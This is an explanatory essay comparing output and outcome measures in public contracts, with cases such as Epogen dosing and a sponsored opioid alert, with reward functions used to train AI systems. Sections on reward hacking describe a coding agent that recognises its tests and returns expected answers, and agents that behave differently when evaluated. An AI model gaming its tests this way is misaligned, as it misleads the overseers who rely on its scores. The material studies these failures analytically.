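# Rewarding the Service or Its Result: Output and Outcome Measures in Public Contracts and AI Reward Functions

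## Outputs, outcomes and why outputs get rewarded

Governments, charities and firms that pay others to provide a service must decide what to pay for. They can pay for units of the service, such as parcels delivered, ambulances sent or drugs prescribed, or for the results they wanted from it, such as goods reaching the right people, patients surviving or infections clearing. Evaluators of public programmes call a unit of service an output and the resulting state of the people served an outcome. Engineers who train AI systems by reward face the same choice when they write the rule that scores what the system does, and finished units of work are usually the easiest thing to score.

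### The results chain

Outputs and outcomes are two stages of the results chain, which evaluators use to plan and check programmes. In the OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), inputs are the money, people, materials and institutions a programme uses. Outputs are the goods and services it produces, outcomes are the short- and medium-term effects of those outputs, and impacts are the ultimate or longer-term changes. Activities, the work itself, come between inputs and outputs. INTRAC's *Outputs, outcomes and impact* (2023), a guide for charities, uses a farming project as its example. Staff buy seeds (input) and drive them out to farms (activity), so the farmers have seeds (output). The farmers plant, harvest and eat or sell the crop (outcome), and in the long run their families live better (impact).

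"Impact" has a second meaning, which people often confuse with the OECD's. Many evaluators use the word for the part of an outcome that the service caused:

impact = outcome with the service − outcome without it

The subtracted term is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people if nobody had served them. Evaluators can never observe it directly, since a patient either took the drug or did not, so they estimate it from similar people who did not receive the service. The OECD acknowledges this narrower usage in its entry on impact evaluation. Payers need this meaning to avoid spending money on recoveries that would have happened anyway.

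Three everyday services look like this when broken into the same stages, with impact in the narrower sense:

| Stage | Parcel delivery | Ambulance dispatch | Prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Vans, drivers, depots | Crews, vehicles, call handlers | A doctor's time, the drug budget |
| Activity | Sorting parcels, driving the route | Assessing the call, choosing a crew | Examining the patient, choosing a drug |
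| Output | A parcel delivered | An ambulance sent | A prescription issued |
| Outcome | The recipient has the goods, intact | The patient survives and recovers | The illness clears or stays under control |
| Impact | The gain over fetching the goods in person | Survival beyond what a lift to hospital would have given | Recovery beyond what the body would have managed alone |

Parcel delivery has the smallest gap between output and outcome. Once the box is at the door, the recipient nearly always has what they ordered, and the exceptions (a box left in the rain, a signature from the wrong flat) tend to produce complaints. The gap is wider for ambulances, because one can go out promptly to someone who was never in danger or to someone no crew could have saved.

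When a doctor prescribes a drug, the output and the outcome can both be much larger than the impact. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor prescribes antibiotics to 100 people with sore throats. Within a week 90 of them are well, but 85 would have been well by then without the drug. The output is 100 prescriptions, the outcome is 90 recoveries, and the impact is the 5 extra recoveries due to the drug. A contract that pays per prescription would pay the doctor for 100, and one that pays per recovery would pay for 90. Neither payment would depend on how many of the recoveries were due to the drug.

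The boundaries are less firm than they look in the table. Digging a well is an activity and the finished well is an output, but INTRAC observes that the difference is sometimes only in the phrasing. The category can also depend on which organisation is being assessed. If a charity's own surgeons operate on eyes, a well-performed operation is an output, but if the charity trains another organisation's surgeons, the training is its output and the operation is an outcome. Nigel Simister, writing for INTRAC, defines outputs as whatever the agency can largely deliver by itself, impact as lasting change in people's lives, and outcomes as everything in between. This test of control is sensible for contracts too, because it focuses on how much the party being paid can bring about alone.

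### Why organisations reward outputs

There are often good reasons to pay for outputs even when outcomes are the goal. Rajala, Laihonen and Vakkuri (2018) collected such reasons from the research literature in *Shifting from Output to Outcome Measurement in Public Administration*. They deliberately built the case against outcome measurement, and warn that each argument depends on its setting and may be untrue. Their review is therefore better evidence of which arguments managers can plausibly make than of how often those arguments are correct.

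The simplest reason outputs get rewarded is that people can count them. An agency has to define its outputs before it can operate, but it can run for decades without agreeing on which outcomes matter. Outcomes may be short-term or long-term, intended or unintended, matters of record or of how people feel, and political parties disagree about which ones to pursue. A health minister and her opponents may never agree on what a healthy population is, but they can agree on how many prescriptions doctors issued last year. Rajala and colleagues also point out that serious outcome studies are costly, because they follow people over long periods with careful methods, and that filling in the forms leaves staff less time for the service.

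Outputs also appear sooner than outcomes. Perrin (2006), in *Moving from Outputs to Outcomes*, reports that officials from twelve countries met in December 2004 to compare their attempts to manage by outcomes, which they had found harder than they expected. Major outcomes usually lie some way in the future, while budgets and contracts are renewed on a much shorter cycle. INTRAC notes that an aid agency that checks only whether farming families ended up better off may learn too late that nobody planted the seeds. Measuring early outcomes, such as planting, partly solves this problem.

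By the OECD's definition, outputs are within the control of the team that delivers them and attributable to it, which is rarely true of outcomes. A city's crime rate depends on unemployment and housing as well as on its police and courts, so a police chief whose salary followed the crime rate would be paid partly for the state of the job market. Perrin's officials concluded that it is not always appropriate to hold managers accountable for higher-level outcomes, though many of their governments still expected managers to think through how their work contributed to them.

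A provider's control over its outputs makes it fair to pay for them, but also makes them easy to inflate. For example, a doctor can decide how many prescriptions she writes but not how many of her patients recover.

This matters little where outputs follow outcomes closely, and Rajala and colleagues acknowledge that a separate outcome measure then adds little. The dispute is over how often outputs follow outcomes that closely, and whether they still do once payment depends on the number of outputs.

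### What managers can see

How well either kind of measure works depends on the agency. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *Bureaucracy* (1989), sorted public agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do and whether they can observe what comes of it. His terms for these were "outputs" and "outcomes". As Burgess, Propper and Wilson (2002), in *Does Performance Monitoring Work?*, point out in their summary of the scheme, his "outputs" are really activities, which economists would call effort. (Their co-author is the economist Deborah Wilson.)

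Wilson called an agency a production organisation if managers can observe both its outputs and its outcomes. In the postal service, for example, they can watch the sorting and check whether the letters arrived. A peacetime army is a procedural organisation, because its commanders can inspect the drills but cannot see whether the army would win a war. Such agencies run on standard procedures and tend to put too much weight on following them. In wartime the army becomes a craft organisation, because headquarters cannot watch every unit in the field but can see whether a unit took a bridge. Headquarters has to rely on a shared sense of mission to keep the units' methods acceptable. Much police work is done in coping organisations, where managers cannot watch officers' encounters on the street or judge the effects with any confidence. These managers can only recruit carefully and respond to complaints.

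Parcel delivery fits the production type. The prescription belongs to the procedural type, where Wilson placed health care providers. Ambulances are harder to classify because dispatch times are recorded, but survival can be observed only if someone links the ambulance log to the hospital's files.

Payment by measured results suits production organisations best, though Burgess and colleagues caution that even there, managers who define the result too narrowly will distort the work. The problem is worse in coping organisations, which tend to end up measuring whatever is easiest to record, and where staff can meet the targets without improving anything. Wilson (1993) returned to the police in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* and dismissed most of the available numbers. He argued that response times, arrest rates and clearance rates (the share of crimes solved) measure process and may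 have no relationship to crime or public order. He wanted much smaller-scale measures taken before and after the police act, though he expected only a minority of police chiefs to adopt them. His examples were calls from one troublesome address, a paid resident's regular count of drug dealers on one street, and a telephone survey of the neighbours.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

Three writers of the 1970s explained why a measure that tracks its purpose well can stop doing so when rewards depend on it. One was Charles Goodhart, an economist who served as Chief Adviser to the Bank of England. He spoke at a conference that the Reserve Bank of Australia called in 1975, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. He was discussing monetary targeting, in which a central bank tries to steer the economy through the quantity of money, and said that "any observed statistical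 regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity Goodhart described may be genuine but depends on the institutions operating when the data were collected. Using the regularity for control changes those institutions. McIntyre (2000) explains that in the monetary case, financial firms can easily invent new kinds of asset, and the old link between money and the economy then breaks down. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 rewording, which is much broader than Goodhart's claim. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give a more careful version of the broad claim, that a metric can help to improve a system up to a point, after which pushing the metric further has no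 effect or does harm.

Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more heavily decision-makers use a quantitative social indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it exists to monitor. One of his examples came from police forces under pressure to raise their clearance rates. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. These confessions raised the clearance rate but undermined justice. Campbell acknowledged that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

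In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, a 1975 article updated as Kerr (1995), the management scholar Steven Kerr faulted whoever designs the reward. He started from the observation that most organisms find out which activities earn rewards and then do those things, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward publications, so their professors publish. Kerr saw nothing wrong or even odd in the professors' behaviour. He blamed the mismatch on, among other causes, a fascination with "objective" criteria and too much attention to highly visible behaviour, which is close to saying that managers reward outputs because they can see them.

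Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that the folly is sometimes deliberate. Organisations often have contradictory goals, and an inconsistent reward system may be how they serve them. A police department, for instance, may need its officers to do something like social work as well as enforce the law. The defence is reasonable, but it requires people who will do B without a reward. Burgess and colleagues found that gaming was common in the British public sector, but they also found evidence that its employees care about more than their bonuses, which suggests that some would.

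### Reward functions and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, such as assigning a driver to a route or writing a reply to a customer. A reward function scores the agent's actions, or their results, as a number. Over many attempts, the training procedure adjusts the agent so that actions that earned high numbers become more likely.

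Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that links each situation to an action or to a set of probabilities over actions. A language model's policy is encoded in billions of numerical weights that no programmer wrote by hand. If r₁, r₂, …, r_T are the rewards at each step of a task, training searches for the policy that maximizes the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. The sum reflects the designer's purpose only as far as the designer managed to write it into the rewards.

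Usually the designer can write only part of the goal into the reward function. A computer can record a delivery scan or a closed support ticket, but it can't directly measure whether the customer is better off. The designer therefore rewards a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Reward hacking occurs when the agent gets a high proxy reward but does poorly on the true objective. Researchers have also defined it formally, by comparing how two reward functions rank the same policies. A standard example is a coding agent that is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests, and that learns to write code which recognises those tests and returns the expected answers but is useless for anything else.

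People who game a measure generally know they are doing it, but reward hacking doesn't require that awareness. If an agent happens to find a shortcut that scores well early in training, further training makes it more likely to use the shortcut again, whether or not anything in the system represents it as cheating. Kerr's professors start with some attachment to teaching that can restrain them, while an agent's restraint has to come from its earlier training or from the reward function itself.

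### Two meanings of "outcome"

Machine-learning researchers use the word "outcome" differently. Their "outcome reward" scores the end product of a task, for example by checking whether the final answer matches the answer key, the tests pass or the ticket is closed, unlike process supervision, which scores the steps along the way. A public auditor would call most of these end products outputs, so "final-result check" is a safer name for this kind of reward.

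An engineer who reads that public bodies should pay for outcomes may think that an outcome reward already pays for outcomes in that sense. For a coding agent, code that passes its tests is an output. The outcome is that the people who use the software can do what they needed to do, and the impact is the part of that outcome caused by the agent's change. The distinction hardly matters for a mathematics problem, since a correct answer may be all that anybody wanted, much as a delivered parcel is nearly all that its recipient wanted. A closed support ticket is more like the prescription. The customer may have got an answer that worked, fixed the fault without help, or given up, and the final-result check gives all three the same score.

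## How far a measure can point away from its purpose

A count of closed tickets suits some help desks much better than others. Economists quantify the difference with a small model that treats the purpose and the measure as two arrows. The loss from using the measure depends on the angle between them. Feltham and Xie introduced the model in 1994, and George Baker added the angle in papers from 2000 and 2002. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a compact version.

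### The angle between value and measure

An agent, here a person or firm working for a payer, splits effort among several activities. Write the efforts as a list, a = (a₁, a₂, …). One unit of activity i is worth fᵢ to the payer and adds gᵢ to the measure, so:

value = f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

measure = g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + …

Effort costs the agent |a|²/2, half the sum of the squared efforts, so each extra unit of an activity is harder than the last. The agent receives a fixed salary plus b for every unit of the measure, and cares about average pay but not about risk.

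The agent therefore maximises b(g·a) − |a|²/2. For each activity the slope of this expression is b·gᵢ − aᵢ, which reaches zero at aᵢ = b·gᵢ. In short:

a = b·g

The payer's values, f, no longer appear in the agent's choice of effort. The agent works exactly in the direction of the measure, and the pay rate b only determines how hard the agent works.

The surplus is value minus the cost of effort. (Salary and bonus cancel out, since they only move money between the two parties.) Putting a = b·g into it gives b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2, which is largest at:

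b* = f·g / |g|²

Since f·g = |f||g|cos θ, where θ is the angle between f and g, the surplus at this best rate is |f|²cos²θ/2. A payer who could reward value directly would get a = f and a surplus of |f|²/2. The best contract on a flawed measure therefore captures a share cos²θ of that surplus. Budde (2006) derives the result in this form in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*. The share is 97% at 10 degrees, half at 45 degrees and zero at 90 degrees.

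Suppose a help desk answers tickets and fixes the faults that generate them. A unit of answering is worth 1 and a unit of fixing is worth 3, but the measure counts only answers. Then f = (1, 3) and g = (1, 0), which gives b* = 1. The staff choose a = (1, 0), producing a value of 1 at a cost of 0.5, for a surplus of 0.5. The ideal effort, (1, 3), would have produced a value of 10 at a cost of 5, for a surplus of 5. The bonus therefore captures a tenth of the possible gain, which is poor but better than no bonus.

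Staff can also provide needless service, a third activity in which they close tickets without solving anything, so that customers have to open new ones. Each unit adds 1 to the count and does 1 unit of damage, so f = (1, 3, −1) and g = (1, 0, 1). Then f·g = 1 − 1 = 0, and the best bonus is zero. If the payer sets b = 1 anyway, the staff choose (1, 0, 1). The benefit of the useful answers and the damage from the needless service cancel out, the effort costs 1, and the surplus is −1. Doubling the bonus lowers the surplus to −4.

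Without the third activity, b = 1 was the right rate, so a payer who hadn't thought of that activity would choose it and expect to gain 0.5. Something like this happened at the American retailer Sears, which until 1992 paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised. Gibbons recounts that mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they didn't need, and that California officials prepared to shut down the repair business across the state. He also cites an opposite case, in which a firm that installs car windshields raised output by switching from salaries to piece rates. Installing windshields is a narrow job and easy to monitor, so the two arrows point in nearly the same direction.

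Past correlation between a measure and its purpose is a bad guide to the angle between them. A company's accounting earnings and share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both, but a manager whose bonus depends on earnings can still neglect the long-term work that the share price reflects. This is one way a measure can fail as Goodhart described, after appearing to track its purpose for years.

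The cosine formula also assumes that the activities are independent and equally difficult. In Budde's example, only one task has value but the measure counts two. The formula gives a share of one half, but the true share is three quarters if doing either task makes the other easier, because the ideal effort then includes some of both. The share depends on where the agent's effort ends up, which the arrows alone don't determine.

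### When flat pay is best

Real employees do many things that nobody specifically pays them for, and a bonus can pull them away from that work. The two-activity help desk doesn't show this problem because it treats the activities as independent. The bonus there produced no fault-fixing, but zero pay would have produced none either.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) added this to the theory. Its running example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and the teacher has to divide limited attention between the two kinds of teaching. Tasks are substitutes if more effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier.

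When there is no risk to worry about and the worker does some of both tasks, their formula for the best pay rate on the measured task reduces to:

b = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value of a little more measured work and B₂ the value of a little more unmeasured work. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's cost function, is the amount of unmeasured work the worker drops for each added unit of measured work. The payer should therefore set the bonus at the value of the measured work it adds minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. With the help desk's values of 1 and 3, the best bonus falls to zero once each extra hour of answering tickets displaces twenty minutes of fixing faults. If the two tasks are complements, the fraction is negative and the payer should offer more than 1.

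In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a builder remodelling a home, the owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but can't measure care and attention to detail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the builder will happily work ten hours a day for a flat wage and doesn't mind how he divides them between care and speed. The job's value is the square root of (hours spent on care × hours spent on speed), so five hours of each gives a value of 5. Any bonus for speed, however small, gives him a reason to move all ten hours to speed, and the value drops to zero. A larger bonus only adds more hours spent on speed, which leaves the value at zero.

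Flat pay is the best choice here even if the builder is indifferent to risk, but only under demanding conditions. The tasks must compete fully for the same attention, the job must be worthless without the unmeasured task, and the builder must be willing to do some useful work without a bonus. Standard single-task models usually assume that nobody works without incentive pay. If that were true of the builder, the owner would get nothing in return for a flat wage.

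The theory offers other remedies. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker, who earns a strong bonus for them, and the rest to a colleague on a flat wage. Or the employer can forbid competing activities instead of paying more for the desired one.

Some evidence on firms' behavior fits this. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein on electronics companies, in which difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a company would employ its own salespeople instead of using independent ones. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) used data on the pay of car dealership managers and indicators of how risky, distorted and open to manipulation each performance measure was. Dealerships appeared to base the main bonus on the best available measure by these criteria and to use additional measures to balance it. These findings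 are decent evidence that employers see the problem, though they don't establish that the contracts solve it.

### What makes a proxy hackable

For AI systems, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked a stricter question: is there any way at all for the proxy reward to go up while the true reward goes down? Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average total rewards that a policy π earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that:

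J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, the two reward functions disagree about which policy is better.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally, so the true reward is (1, 1, 1). If the proxy rewards only the attic, (1, 0, 0), the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2). The proxy (1, 1, 0) is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all, because no plan that scores higher on this proxy is worse for the owner.

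That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 on both reward functions. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 from the proxy but 1 from the true reward, so the attic policy scores higher on the proxy even though it is worse.

The general theorem covers all stationary stochastic policies, which choose actions with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. Two reward functions are unhackable on this set only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Potential-based shaping, a way of adding rewards for progress, is one change that preserves the ranking. The theorem applies when there are finitely many states and actions, there are at least two actions, every state is reachable, and rewards don't depend on earlier history.

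A policy's average reward is a weighted sum, with the reward for each action in each state weighted by how often the policy takes it. The two reward functions are again arrows, like f and g. Unless they point the same way after accounting for the environment's constraints, some small change in the probabilities raises one average reward and lowers the other. This holds for any set of policies that leaves room for small changes in every direction, so it doesn't help to consider only policies that already score well on the proxy, or only policies with almost no randomness. A finite list of policies can avoid this problem, as the robot's list of rooms did.

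In Baker's model, a measure one degree away from its purpose still captures 99.97% of the surplus, but two reward functions whose rankings differ that slightly are still hackable. The definition requires only that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one, however small the loss and whether or not training would ever find the change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to produce hacking. They still advise developers to check a policy trained on a learned reward before releasing it, which seems right given how few pairs of reward functions the theorem leaves unhackable.

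### Which reward errors harm training

Whether a wrong reward does damage also depends on how training searches. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient, the usual method for training language models by reward. It adjusts the model so that outputs scoring above its current average become more likely. In the simplest case they analyse, the upward push on an output is:

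push = probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 but the model produces it only 1% of the time. A mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and appears 30% of the time, and everything else gets −1. The average reward is then −0.44. The push training gives an answer is its probability times the gap between its reward and the average. That is 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014, for the best answer and 0.30 × 1.24, or about 0.37, for the mediocre one, which is 26 times as strong. Training can move nearly all the probability to the mediocre answer and then stall, because the push fades once one answer dominates.

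This leads to a less obvious classification of reward errors:

| Error in the reward | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores above the best one | Harmful: training can end in reward hacking |
| A bad but common output gets a middling score | Harmful: training can stall on it |
| An output's score is wrong but stays below the model's starting average | Usually harmless, unless that output was the best one |
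| An output the model almost never produces gets a wrong score | Harmless if the output is rare enough for the length of training |
| A mediocre but common output gets a low score | Helpful: training moves past it to something better |

The proof behind the entry on rare outputs applies only if their starting probability is below a limit, which shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. If a support agent almost never closes a ticket prematurely at the start, rewarding premature closure may have no effect in a short run, but the proof doesn't rule out an effect in a long one.

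The mathematics covers only one prompt, a simplified model and exact calculations of each update, so the experiments matter. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to begin the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction obeyed, and the other gave a point only for obeying both. When the model started out much better at one instruction, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the model was about equally likely to obey either instruction at the start, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so this isn't a general argument against rewarding part of a job. The model can learn from an all-or-nothing reward only if it occasionally succeeds completely.

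Predicting the damage in advance is harder. The same team trained four language models with 13 reward models, which are systems that learn from human preferences how to score outputs. They adjusted the standard accuracy test to exclude errors likely to be harmless. The adjusted test usually predicted the results of training better, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The main comparison used another reward model in place of the true reward, so even this modest result depends on a proxy.

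### From paid people to trained agents

In AI training, the closest equivalent to the bonus b is the strength of optimisation, meaning how far training pushes the policy towards a higher score. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its starting behaviour. In Baker's notation, suppose training maximises g·a − β|a|²/2, where a now measures this movement and β is the size of the penalty. The solution is a = g/β, which is the employee's response with b = 1/β. A weaker penalty, or longer training under a weak one, acts like a higher bonus. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) also treats the language model as the agent in a contract, with a penalty of this general kind limiting its response.

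The analogy is weaker for effort, which is a real burden on an employee, while the corresponding penalty in a training formula only limits optimisation. The value alone is f·a = b(f·g). For the two-activity help desk this equals b, so stronger optimisation produces more value even though the measure misses the most important activity. With needless service included, it is zero however strong the optimisation. If each needless answer did 2 units of damage instead of 1, f·g would be −1, and every increase in optimisation would make customers worse off.

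Risk aversion limits how strongly employers reward a measure, but AI training may lack this limit. If a worker dislikes risk and luck affects the measure, the best pay rate falls to f·g/(|g|² + rσ²), where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance due to luck. With rσ² = 1, the two-activity bonus drops from 1 to 0.5. Employers therefore choose weaker incentives even when the measure is sound, which also limits the distortion a flawed measure can cause. Ordinary reward training maximises an average, so it lacks this reason for weaker incentives.

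Whether AI agents have anything like a conscience is a more open question. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI agents and includes a number, λ, for how far an agent's behaviour follows the evaluation rather than the designer's real aims. In the model, the agent treats an unmeasured part of the job as if its importance were only (1 − λ) times the true figure. The paper proposes estimating λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

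Suppose an agent divides 10 units of effort between answering tickets and fixing faults, which have importance 1 and 3 as before, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers only answers, at their correct weight of 1. At λ = 0 the agent spends 1 unit on answers and 9 on fixes, for a total value of 10. The value is still 9.6 at λ = 0.5, but it drops to 5.8 at λ = 0.9 and approaches 3.2 as λ approaches 1. Giving the real goal some weight preserves most of the value, but the value falls quickly as that weight nears zero.

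An AI has to get that attachment from earlier training. The equivalent of flat pay for an AI is leaving a measure out of training. That may be the best choice for a language model that already handles customers reasonably well, as a flat wage was for the willing builder. But if a system learns only from the reward, nothing would train it to do the job without the measure.

Wang and Huang go further and call distortion inevitable whenever an evaluation has fewer dimensions than the task, but their proof also assumes that some dimensions receive no weight. Without that assumption, a single number can combine every dimension at its correct weight, as a measure equal to f·a would, and cause no distortion. The assumption is realistic for most help desks, but it doesn't have to hold.

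Their argument about tools is more useful. An agent can misuse any one of its tools, or combine any two badly. If every pair interacts, there are at least 55 things to check with 10 tools and at least 5,050 with 100. A developer who writes five checks per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools but only 10% with 100. The count gives every possible fault equal weight, though, and a bad interaction between two tools that the agent rarely combines may do very little harm.

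## Paying for each act: prescriptions, births in hospital and refusals

A fee for each unit of service rewards needless units as much as useful ones, just as counting answers did at the help desk. For about twenty years, American dialysis clinics were paid this way for a drug that was expensive, easy to give in larger amounts and dangerous in excess.

### Erythropoietin in American dialysis clinics

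Failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that prompts the body to produce red blood cells, so most dialysis patients are anaemic. A manufactured version, sold as Epogen, reached the US market in 1989. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, also covers most Americans with kidney failure at any age, so almost every dialysis clinic depended on its payment rule.

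At first Medicare paid $40 each time a clinic gave the drug, for any dose up to 10,000 units. Clinics kept more of the $40 if they gave less, and critics complained that doses were too low. In 1991 Medicare switched to $11 per 1,000 units (later $10). Any clinic that could buy the drug for less than that now profited from every extra unit, and average doses climbed through the 1990s.

Higher doses of epoetin raise the red cell count, which many doctors expected to help. *The Effects of Normal as Compared with Low Hematocrit Values* (Besarab et al., 1998) tested this on 1,233 dialysis patients with heart disease, aiming for a normal red cell level in half of them and a low one in the rest. The trial was stopped early, with 183 deaths in the normal group and 150 in the low group, because a benefit had become very unlikely. *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh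 et al., 2006) found clearer harm among 1,432 patients who were not yet on dialysis. In the high-target group, 125 patients died, had a heart attack or stroke, or went into hospital with heart failure, against 97 in the low-target group. Both trials randomised the blood target and not the dose, so they can't separate the effect of the drug from the effect of thicker blood, though the distinction hardly matters to a clinic deciding whether to give more.

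In January 2011 Medicare bundled the drug into a single payment per dialysis session, which turned each extra dose from a source of income into a cost. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *End-Stage Renal Disease* (2012) that clinics used about 23% less of the bundled drugs per patient in 2011 than in 2007, mainly because they cut back on erythropoietin and its close relatives. The payment change doesn't explain the whole drop, since the drug regulator also told doctors in June 2011 to dose more cautiously. The single payment also gave clinics a reason to give too little, so Medicare began cutting payments by up to 2% for clinics that did badly on quality measures. At first, these included having too many patients with blood counts that were too low or too high.

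Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues (2020) better isolated the clinics' motives in *How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance*, using Medicare claims for nearly a million patients to follow more than 1,200 independent clinics that large chains bought over 12 years. The chains got bigger discounts on drugs, so they earned more from each unit. After a takeover, a clinic's Epogen doses rose by 129%. Its patients became 4.2% more likely to go into hospital in a given month, and survival among new patients fell by 1.3% to 2.9%.

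The chains also replaced nurses with less-skilled technicians and put fewer patients on the transplant waiting list, so the extra Epogen is only one possible cause of the deaths. The rise in doses is much harder to excuse, because a change of ownership doesn't double the amount of a drug that patients need.

### An alert that a drug maker paid for

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, could reach tens of thousands of doctors with one rule in its software, while the chains had taken years to change habits at 1,200 clinics. It gave doctors free electronic health records software and earned money from advertisers and drug companies. According to the US Justice Department, it asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to build an alert that would increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids. Reporters soon identified the sponsor as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin.

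The alert was a set of ordinary if-then rules that ran while a doctor had a patient's chart open. It prompted the doctor to take steps that each look like conscientious medicine: record a pain score, then assess the pain more fully, then write a treatment plan from a list of options that included extended-release opioids. Prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion let drug companies help choose the guidelines behind its sponsored alerts, the conditions that triggered them and sometimes the wording, and that the resulting alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards.

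Practice Fusion had sold the alert to its sponsor by estimating that it would bring almost 3,000 additional patients and as much as $11.3 million in revenue, Bloomberg reported in January 2020. The alert fired about 230 million times between July 2016 and the spring of 2019. Doctors who saw it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not, though the two groups were not randomly assigned.

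In January 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. The settlement also covered other sponsored alerts and false statements about the software's certification. People chose the triggers by hand, without machine learning, to increase sales, and their sales pitch gave prosecutors evidence of that aim. A system that learned its prompts by trial and error, with prescriptions as the reward, could arrive at something similar without anyone writing down the aim.

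### Cash for births in Indian health facilities

Paying for each act can disappoint even when everyone does what the payer asked. In 2005 India launched Janani Suraksha Yojana ("safe motherhood scheme"), which pays women to give birth in a health facility instead of at home. In the states with the fewest facility births, a rural mother received 1,400 rupees, then about $30, and the community health worker who supported her received up to 600. The government hoped trained staff would save mothers and babies who would have died at home.

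The number of facility births rose enormously. National surveys put them at 39% of births in 2005–06 and 79% in 2015–16. Whether the scheme saved lives is much less clear, and the answer depends on the comparison:

| Study | Comparison | Finding on deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues (2010), *India's Janani Suraksha Yojana* | Mothers who received the payment against similar mothers who did not | About 2.3 fewer newborn deaths per 1,000 live births |
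| Randive and colleagues (2013), *India's Conditional Cash Transfer Programme* | 284 districts in nine states with different shares of facility births | No significant link with mothers' deaths |
| Powell-Jackson and colleagues (2015), *Financial Incentives in Health* | Districts as the scheme expanded at different speeds | No strong evidence of fewer newborn deaths |

The encouraging result comes from the weakest comparison. Women who reach a clinic and collect the money may be healthier, better informed or closer to a road than women who don't, and matching them on survey answers removes only some of that difference. The district comparisons avoid much of this problem, but deaths in childbirth are rare enough that these comparisons could miss a moderate benefit. India's maternal death rate fell from 254 per 100,000 live births in 2004–06 to 130 in 2014–16, but it was already falling before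 the scheme, and much else in India changed in those years.

A likely reason for the weak results is the poor care women received when they arrived. Chaturvedi and colleagues (2014) gave written emergency cases to birth attendants in Madhya Pradesh, one of the scheme's main states, and the average score was 5.4 out of 20. A woman who is bleeding heavily gains little from reaching an attendant who can't treat her. The scheme paid according to where women gave birth, which officials could verify, and left attendants' skill to other programmes. This was still a reasonable first step, because attendants can only help the women who come to them.

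### How Medicare pays for a refusal

Fees for treatment encourage too much of it, so a payer might instead reward someone for denying treatment. Medicare began doing this on 1 January 2026 with the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which is due to run until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One technology company in each state reviews services that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, considers prone to waste or fraud. These include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS encourages the companies to use AI. A doctor can request approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the company review the bill before Medicare pays it.

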